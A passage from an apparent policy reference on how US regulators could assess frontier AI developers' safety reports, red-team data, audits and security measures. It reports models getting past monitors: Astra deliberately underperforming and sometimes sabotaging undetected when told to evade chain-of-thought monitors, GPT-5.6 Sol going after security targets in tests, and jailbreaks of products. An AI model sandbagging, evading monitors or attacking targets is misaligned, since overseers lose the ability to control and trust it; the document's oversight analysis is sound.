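An average can hide a much worse result. If 99 experts gained nothing and one gained 1,000%, the average gain would again be 10%. That one expert could matter more to national defence than the other 99, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

The best ten results alone don't show how dangerous the model is, though, because in any group of 100 some people do better by luck or because they already know more. An official would want to know how the ten succeeded. If eight of them used the same trick, anyone who learned it could probably use it too, so the higher figure is the one to worry about. If they had nothing in common, the company could give them a second task and see whether they did well again.

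A reader cannot answer those questions from a summary, so the institute asked for the raw inputs and outputs of every red-team exercise. It also asked for the test methods and scenarios, the setting in which the model ran, the errors and vulnerabilities found, the limitations of the method, and any outliers the company had left out of its results.

Raw data take a long time to read. If each of the 100 experts produced 200 pages of exchanges with the model, BIS would receive 20,000 pages from one exercise. The pages are also dangerous to store, because the most successful exchanges show how to get help from the model and may contain the help itself. Their theft could do more harm than the theft of Larkfield's list of security measures.

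If a company could not share its raw data, the institute would still require it to report at least the range and distribution of the results. That information would show that the average at Larkfield was misleading, but not why. Every report should include at least this much.

To check the explanation, officials could read a selection of exchanges on the company's premises. This reference suggests the ten most alarming exchanges and ten others that the officials pick at random, because the company did the scoring and may have marked a dangerous answer as harmless. If it had mislabeled five of the 90 exchanges outside the top ten, ten random picks would have about a 45% chance of including at least one of them, and 30 picks would have about an 87% chance.

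### Who did the testing

A full set of results can still give false comfort if the testers were not up to the job. A software engineer who gets a vague answer about growing a virus may not recognise the one useful sentence in it, or know what to ask next. The institute wanted each red-team report to include an anonymised profile of every evaluator, with at least:

- the person's field of expertise and years of experience in it;
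- previous experience of red-teaming AI systems;
- professional certifications;
- the type of employer, such as a consulting firm, a nonprofit or an AI developer;
- any financial or professional ties that might look like a conflict of interest.

Suppose Larkfield and a competitor each report that 40 testers found little danger. The profiles show that Larkfield used 35 microbiologists, and its competitor used three microbiologists and 37 general contractors. An official should give the competitor's result much less weight.

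Anonymity protects testers from pressure and from foreign recruiters, but it makes their profiles hard to verify. A detailed profile may also identify the tester, because few people have worked on one family of viruses for 25 years and previously had a job at a government laboratory. Giving experience in ranges, such as "more than ten years", would reduce this risk. The company could keep the names on its premises, where an inspector could check a few of the profiles and talk to the testers. Otherwise, a company could invent its experts. Even a genuine profile doesn't show how hard the expert tried or how difficult their questions were.

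Organisations that test models should disclose their constraints as well. METR (2026) opened its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Readers would want to know about these constraints before relying on the findings, although the constraints do not mean that the findings are wrong.

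### A confidential channel for workers

The other 49 could easily spot the manager's lie about the eleven employees, since they know they can copy the weights. Some of them might tell BIS if they had a safe way to do so and knew what the company had reported.

IAPS proposed a confidential channel for this purpose. It argued that a developer's own researchers are the most likely to see a dangerous capability first, and may fear reprisal if they raise it internally. The channel would also help when researchers honestly disagree about what a test result means and the company reports the reading that suits its plans. IAPS wanted voluntary reporting to be open to third parties as well as company staff, which would cover an outside tester whose findings a developer had left out.

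Events at OpenAI in October 2026 show why workers may hesitate to contact a regulator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said it was still committed to working with outside assessors. An outsider cannot easily tell who is right, but an employee at any developer who read both accounts would probably want clear legal protection before contacting a regulator.

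The institute used "confidential" and "anonymous" almost interchangeably, but an official would treat the two differently. BIS knows who sent a confidential report and can ask for more, whereas an anonymous report may leave it with a single paragraph and no way to reply. The channel should accept both kinds of report.

BIS would also have to follow up without exposing the worker. If only three people knew about the hidden training run and BIS asked about it the next morning, the company would have a short list of suspects. If BIS routinely asked every company for a few randomly chosen records, it could add the relevant one to a request with less risk of revealing that someone had reported it.

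A channel for workers is probably the best way to find lies, including the hidden run. It is much weaker against mistakes, because workers can't report a problem nobody knows about, such as the wrong limit in Ohio. Some workers' reports will be wrong or malicious, so BIS should investigate each one rather than treat it as proof.

### Measures that exist but do not work

BIS could confirm every entry in Larkfield's register and still overestimate how safe its model was. According to MeriTalk (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal activities for Congress, reported in November 2026 that its investigators had got past the safeguards of four widely used AI platforms in covert tests.

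Protections that customers never see can also fail. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, as METR reported in October 2026. OpenAI could truthfully have told a regulator that this monitoring was in force. Neither an honest employee nor a careful comparison of filings would necessarily have revealed the weaknesses, so someone had to attack the system to find them.

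A regulator with few technical staff would need outsiders to do much of this work. How far it could trust their findings depends on who pays them, what they are allowed to see and who they report to.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, six companies made voluntary commitments formally called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to work with an external auditor, who would assess whether its controls were "operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor who did this properly at Larkfield would test the limit in Ohio and find that it was ten times too high.

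The auditor's report would go to a committee of the company's board. The accord includes no promise to send it to any government agency, so BIS would learn about the limit only if Larkfield chose to share the finding.

CNA (2026) lists the dates that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
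| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

A company may hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor will use. This order could help if the auditor gets to criticise a draft, but companies could also write standards they already meet.

### Embedded evaluators

Some developers have gone further and let outsiders work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require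 narrow redactions. METR can question those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

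| Outside check | Who pays | What the outsiders may see | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Apparently METR, from its own funds | Most of what the company's risk assessors see | The public, with narrow redactions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled in October 2026 | Not settled in October 2026 |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | Presumably the company that hires it | Not specified in the accord | A committee of the company's board |

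An auditor paid by the company it assesses may soften a finding to keep the customer. Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty's arrangement would not meet that standard, even if its staff are honest. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would fund the work themselves. METR can probably afford this, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but few other evaluators could.

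Evaluators with good access and no financial conflict of interest can still be too few to check everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of them. His objection is reasonable, particularly for a company with about 30,000 AI agents at work. But six people can check selected claims well, and they could choose those claims from a register of measures.

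For this purpose, METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports may be a better model than a general search for problems. For a 2025 review of a report on sabotage by AI models, METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, received written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that the public could not see. A reviewer working this way could find weak reasoning and contradictions in a quarterly report. But the reviewer would be easier to fool than an inspector who looked at the servers, because the company supplies most of the evidence.

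#### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but thought the terms fell well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. The projects are short pilots, and the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

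Each of the four assessors covers a different subject. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Thezvi points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the most important omission for a regulator trying to verify a register of measures.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing a finding based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to the finding or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Suppose the same terms applied at Larkfield and an engineer told an evaluator that 60 people could copy the weights. The evaluator would need Larkfield's confirmation or independent proof before publishing the number. This requirement is reasonable for a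 public report, since an employee may be mistaken, but a confidential report to BIS should be able to include the allegation, marked as unconfirmed.

### State audits and government assessors

Two states have started to regulate audits. Illinois's frontier-AI law will require annual safety audits from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes new California laws that create a process for validating auditors.

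An Illinois audit would probably be more thorough than a quarterly report, but it would happen less often. If an auditor finished in March and the company removed a protection in April, the next auditor might not discover this for nearly a year, whereas a change report would be due within three months. The two would work well together if the auditor used the company's latest register as a checklist, and the company had to give BIS the auditor's findings and a list of anything the auditor requested but did not receive.

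A registry of auditors can make it harder for a developer to hire a firm that lacks the skills or independence for the work, but it cannot reveal whether a registered auditor missed something or whether Larkfield's figure of eleven is true.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) discusses a June 2026 executive order under which the director of the National Security Agency both helps to set a classified standard for AI models' cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The paper recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors who wouldn't be paid with developers' money. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the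 final decision.

BIS would be in a similar position if it wrote the questions, judged the answers and chose what to inspect. A research centre could test some of the measures on its behalf, but this would take more time and give another organisation access to the secrets. If a company had 40 measures and the centre tested a different ten each quarter, it would test them all within a year. The company should not know which ten are next.

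## Judging risk to national defence from the reports

Even with every developer's register of measures, an official still has to decide whether any of the models endangers national defence. The Future of Life Institute hoped BIS would use the reports to judge each model's effect on defence, taking into account the company's whole safety and security record, but it did not explain how. BIS gave no method either, though its notice sets out what it wanted to know.

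### What counts as national defence

The Defense Production Act's definition of national defence, which BIS quoted in the Federal Register, is broad. It covers programmes to produce or build things for military or energy use, help to foreign countries with their armed forces or critical infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity. Under this definition, a model that could help someone shut down a power grid matters to national defence, but one that gives bad advice about mortgages does not.

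BIS also pointed out that, under the statute, the international competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support defence. An official therefore has to consider the harm that delaying a model's release could do, as well as the risk it could reduce. Holding a model back for three months may keep it from criminals, but companies that make radar can't use it during that time either.

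BIS's reasons for wanting the reports can be summarised as four questions. The table lists the report entries that would help answer each one.

| Question | Entries that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Can defence suppliers obtain the models? | Planned training runs and clusters; who owns the weights; pauses in training or release |
| Are the models reliable? | Tests of safety and reliability; incidents in which a model acted outside its instructions |
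| Are they secure against attack? | Protection of weights and training; access by staff, contractors and AI agents; the security level of each site; breaches |
| Could adversaries misuse them? | Dangerous-capability tests; deployment safeguards; urgent notices about new capabilities |

The security entries come closest to covering what an official needs to judge risk to national defence. To assess supply, the official could count the models in development but would not learn whether a developer was willing to sell to a missile manufacturer, or at what price.

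The illustrative baseline form's eight fields cover dangerous capabilities but not ordinary mistakes, so the form is weak on reliability. A model that misreads one radar image in 200 may have no dangerous capability, but that error rate matters a great deal to a company building an air-defence system. BIS wanted to know how developers train their models to respond to different kinds of input and how they test the results, so the form needs a ninth field for this. Even then, a developer of general-purpose models will rarely have tested its model on radar images, so the air-defence company would have to do that itself.

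### Five steps and three levels of concern

The method below is original to this reference and is mainly for the questions about security and misuse. The official works through its steps in order.

| Step | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| 1. What can the model do? | **Ordinary:** no more than free models can. **Serious:** it makes a trained attacker much more effective. **Grave:** it can do an expert attacker's work unsupervised. |
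| 2. Who could obtain or misuse it? | Customers, criminals, insiders, foreign intelligence services, or the model itself |
| 3. Would the measures in place stop them? | Probably, possibly or no |
| 4. How good is the evidence? | Outsiders tested the measures, the developer tested them, or the developer only asserts that they work |
| 5. Which way do the last quarters point? | Improving, steady or worsening |

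The starting level of concern depends on the model's capability. It is routine if the capability is ordinary, elevated if it is serious and urgent if it is grave. The official then adjusts that level separately for each route to harm, such as theft by a criminal gang. The level falls by one if the measures would probably stop that route and outsiders have tested them. It rises by one, to urgent at most, if the relevant protections have been getting weaker or a promised repair is late. The highest level for any route becomes the level for the whole model.

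If the level of concern is routine, the official waits for the next report. If it is elevated, the official sends the company questions immediately. If it is urgent, inspectors visit within weeks, and the government considers whether to warn defence suppliers that use the model.

A weakened protection can count twice under these rules, once because it no longer stops an attacker and again because it has weakened. The double counting is deliberate, because a company that has missed one repair date will probably miss others, and the official has to consider the next quarter as well as the last one.

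### Two developers with the same snapshot

Ardley and Brackwell are fictional developers. Each has a model that completes 60% of the same set of network-attack tasks, while the best free model completes 25%. On 15 October, each notifies BIS that it plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in December. Their snapshot reports are identical, so an official with no other information would rank the two companies equally.

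Their cumulative records look like this:

| | Ardley | Brackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 15 April | One site, at security level 3 after an outside test. Twelve people can copy the weights. Outside testers got past the product's safeguards in 3% of attempts. | Main site at level 3 and backup site at level 2, by its own assessment. Backup upgrade planned for June. Ninety people can copy the weights. Its own testers got past the safeguards in 3% of attempts. |
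| Changes, 15 July | Eight people can copy the weights. | 140 people can copy the weights. Backup upgrade overdue. |
| Changes, 15 October | None, after a check of every measure | 180 people can copy the weights. Backup upgrade still overdue, with no new date. |

Both models are serious, so concern about each starts at elevated. Level 3 on RAND's scale should stop a criminal gang but not a leading state's hackers. The official reaches these results:

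| Route | Ardley | Brackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by a criminal gang | Routine | Urgent |
| Theft by a leading state's hackers | Elevated | Urgent |
| Misuse by a customer | Routine | Elevated |

Brackwell's backup site would not stop a gang, and its protections against theft have been getting weaker, so concern about theft rises to urgent. According to the reports, its safeguards against misuse by customers perform as well as Ardley's, but only Brackwell has tested them, so concern about misuse stays at elevated.

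Ardley's overall risk rating is elevated, and Brackwell's is urgent. Ardley's model is still a poor choice for a weapon system, because its security would probably not keep out a foreign intelligence service. The official should ask Ardley what it would need to reach level 4, and send inspectors to Brackwell's backup site.

A single full description of both companies' measures on 15 October would have shown some of this, including the level 2 site and the 180 people. But it would not have shown the official whether 180 was up from 90 or down from 400, or that Brackwell had missed its own deadline. Without that history, Brackwell would have stayed at "elevated" on all three routes, and the two companies would have had the same overall level.

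### Why the steps have no scores

Multiplying a score for a model's capability by a score for its protections can hide which models need attention. Suppose an official scores capability from 1 (ordinary) to 3 (grave) and protections from 1 (strong) to 3 (absent). A model with grave capabilities and strong protections gets 3 × 1 = 3, and an ordinary model with no protections gets 1 × 3 = 3. The first needs attention for as long as it exists, but the developer of the second could post it online without giving attackers anything new.

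The ranking also depends on arbitrary point values. A model with a serious capability and middling protections scores 2 × 2 = 4, which puts it ahead of the model with a grave capability, which scores 3. If the official gives a grave capability 5 points instead of 3, that model scores 5 and moves ahead, though neither model has changed. The categories only rank capabilities by severity, and nobody has evidence that grave is 1.5 or 2.5 times as bad as serious.

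Multiplying probability by loss makes sense when both numbers are real. If a model had a 2% chance of being stolen each year and its theft would cost the country $10 billion, the expected loss would be $200 million a year. Nobody has reliable figures for the probability or the loss.

Moving concern up or down by a level is also crude arithmetic, but the official can give the reason for each move in a sentence, and the company can dispute the reason or fix the problem. Brackwell can do much more with "urgent, because your upgrade is more than three months late" than with a score of 7.3.

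### What the method cannot see

Developers' reports contain almost nothing about adversaries' intentions. An official can work out from them who would be able to steal Brackwell's model, but not whether anyone is trying. A foreign service might be preparing to steal Ardley's model and have no interest in Brackwell's. The intelligence agencies may know, so the official should ask them before deciding where to send inspectors.

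Foreign developers would not file with BIS, and neither would an American company that was hiding a training run. These missing reports can make American protections look more important than they are. If a foreign company gave away a model that completed 60% of the attack tasks, both invented models would immediately become ordinary, however carefully Ardley guarded its weights. The government therefore has to test foreign models too, or the first step will go wrong.

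A good record may also reflect good drafting, since a company with skilled lawyers can describe average protections in precise, confident entries. Worse, the method can penalise honesty. Concern about Brackwell rose partly because the company reported its own delays, and would have stayed at "elevated" if Brackwell had left the missed upgrade and the wider access out of its reports.

The regulator can limit the damage from misleading reports by giving no credit for untested claims. It could also treat a problem that a company found and reported as less serious than the same problem found by an inspector. But a dishonest company with good writers would still get a better assessment than it deserved until someone checked its claims.

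### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how far the method can be applied using public facts. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) placed the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

#### What Astra can do, and who might misuse it

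A model is Critical under the framework if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. These discoveries are better evidence of a grave capability than the perfect score, because the model could not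 have memorised them.

OpenAI planned for two ways Astra's cyber capabilities could cause severe harm. Malicious users might use the model to attack a target, or the model might attack something without permission. A defence official would also consider theft of the model's weights. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later, but that limit would not restrain someone who stole the weights.

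#### The measures and the evidence for them

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 got past the model's own refusals, down from about two in five. Real attackers may not succeed at that rate, because separate programs also screen for misuse and an answer may be useless, but they can keep trying after a refusal.

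In another test, based on its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and left tempting security targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes this result less reassuring. Some of the monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. A model with those abilities could in principle recognise a test and behave well only because it was being tested. OpenAI stressed that the evasion occurred mostly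 in tests that asked for it, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

A change report would need two entries for this monitoring, both under the same number. OpenAI strengthened the monitoring by extending it to all outside use of Astra with tools, but it also became weaker because the chain of thought now reveals less.

OpenAI lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints as measures against theft. Neither document gives the details of access, storage and security level that a baseline report would supply.

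#### Direction and timing

The recent quarters give mixed evidence about the risk. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and its models went from High to Critical in about seven months. It says it strengthened its safeguards with every launch in between. Meanwhile, its ability to monitor the model's reasoning fell, and the product kept changing. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Safeguards that work while a customer watches one task may not be enough for an agent that runs continuously, so an official would want new tests.

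Astra starts with a rating of urgent and stays there, because the test figures in the two September documents are OpenAI's own and so don't justify a reduction for any route. This rating would justify an inspection, but it would not show that OpenAI was wrong to release the model.

A regulator could conclude that Astra can do dangerous work in cybersecurity and that, in OpenAI's tests, it resists misuse better than its predecessor. The regulator would still not know whether the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service, whether the model will behave in use as it does in tests, or whether any adversary is using it.

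Defence suppliers would have a different worry, because the safeguards against misuse also make Astra less dependable. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, and that a task running through OpenAI's programming interface will then stop. A contractor could find in the morning that an overnight job had stopped partway through.

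The next quarterly date, 15 October, fell after the release, so the regulator could have learned of the Critical rating in time only from an urgent notice. If OpenAI had been required to send one within a week of crossing its own threshold, counted from its announcement, the notice would have been due on 8 September, five days after the release. OpenAI had warned of a possible Critical rating on 7 August, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence on 18 August. If the week had run from the first credible sign, the notice would have been due by 14 August at the latest, nearly three weeks before the release.

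### A classified test before release

The federal government has its own way to examine a model before release. President Trump set it up in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a review in four stages:

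1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

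Developers take part voluntarily. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The benchmark could supply a capability result that the developer did not produce, which developers' reports lack. Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that was dangerous because of its knowledge of pathogens. The order doesn't require a company to report how many people can copy the weights or whether it has weakened any protections since its last model. It also requires no reports after release, when Brackwell's kind of decline would begin.

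Developers and suppliers also have trouble predicting the review's results. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but wants the government to publish the categories of capability that bring a model under review. She points out that the government has long published the key lengths that matter under its export rules for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She also wants a model to go ahead by default when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a legal power and states its reasons. According to De Mooy, however, the White House intended to keep the whole framework secret.

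The choice of trusted partners directly affects whether defence suppliers can obtain these models. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the government has no public criteria for choosing these partners, and asks NIST to write some. Until NIST does, a company that makes submarine parts can't know how to qualify.

Quarterly reports and the benchmark would work better together than alone. Suppose Ardley reported that its new model completed 38% of its attack tasks, but the NSA's test put the model far above the threshold. An official with both results would know that Ardley's tests were too easy, and would trust its other figures less.

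### The June export-control order

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took much stronger action against two models already on the market. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5, its most advanced model, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer.

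The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the warning came from Amazon, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) mentions other companies as well.

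Gold reports that the government believed the jailbreak gave users of Fable the capabilities of Mythos. But Anthropic said that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

Anthropic and the government disagree about the first step of the method. Concern should have been routine if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, and urgent if the government was right. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic had an obvious interest in its version being believed and the government did not publish its evidence.

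With a standing record, officials would at least have had better questions to ask on 12 June. They could have looked up how often testers had got past Fable's safeguards before, and how quickly Anthropic had fixed earlier jailbreaks. It would have been especially useful to know that Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. An official who had seen this in the record could have asked the company to search the data for signs that anyone had used the technique, and waited a day or two for the answer before deciding whether to cut off every foreign user.

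But better information might not have changed the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Commerce Department's own AI evaluators seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but this apparently had little effect on the outcome.

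In late June the government let about 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again. It removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. By De Mooy's count, the shutdown lasted 19 days. The order was meant to protect national security, but during the shutdown a defence supplier that had built its work around either model would have had to find another model.

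The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out what Anthropic had agreed to in return. Anthropic would look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on standards and future releases, and inform the government of any malicious activity. This duty to report malicious activity applies to one company, and the published account of the letter mentions no dates or format.

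The episode would also affect how candidly developers wrote quarterly reports. The Defense Production Act does not appear to give BIS the power to stop a release, but the Commerce Department, its parent department, stopped one through export controls, which BIS administers. Developers would know that the department could shut down their products in an evening. This gives them a reason to fix problems, but also to describe them vaguely in reports to BIS. If the regulator published how it would respond to each level of concern, developers might be less afraid to admit a weakness.

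### Who would do the work

BIS listed its Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security as the contact for the 2024 proposed rule. That office would be well suited to questions about supply, but it is less clear that its staff could judge whether a safeguard that is bypassed in 3% of attempts is performing well or terribly.

The Commerce Department has a centre for that kind of judgement, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. Intelligence agencies would have to advise on who might attack.

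Reading the reports would need only a small staff. BIS could expect up to 60 reports a year. If two analysts each spent two weeks on every report, the work would take 9,600 hours, or between five and six full-time posts. This would cost about $1.6 million a year, assuming $300,000 a post. Inspections and independent tests of the models would cost far more.

#### The centre's budget and staff

CAISSI would struggle to afford even to read the reports. Reading alone would take about a sixth of its $10 million annual budget, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The fullest account of the centre's condition is the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which PBS News also carried on 8 November as *AP sources* (2026).

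Transformer gives a different comparison, with the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's. The two comparisons are compatible, because Transformer counts about $15 million for the centre in 2026, including half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million, or roughly $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is nearly six times the centre's funding with the loan included, and nearly nine times the $10 million it has without the loan.

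The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. Transformer does not give a headcount for the American centre, but reports that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington. Even so, the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre.

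The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since then.

Congress could give the centre more money. Transformer reported in July that one House bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most a budget rule then allowed, and that a draft of a larger bill would authorise $100 million. With $20 million, the centre could read quarterly reports and carry out some inspections without giving up its present work. Testing every developer's models and safeguards would probably require a budget closer to the British one.

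#### Independence from the White House

Officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally.

In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that the government might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, which could happen even if the critics were right.

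Political pressure is a greater danger for quarterly reports than for published assessments. The reports would be confidential, so outsiders could not notice if a company in favour with the White House were judged more leniently than one out of favour. Written reasons for each step would offer some protection. If an analyst rated Brackwell urgent and someone more senior changed the rating to routine, the file should show who made the change, at which step and on what evidence. An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could then ask about it.
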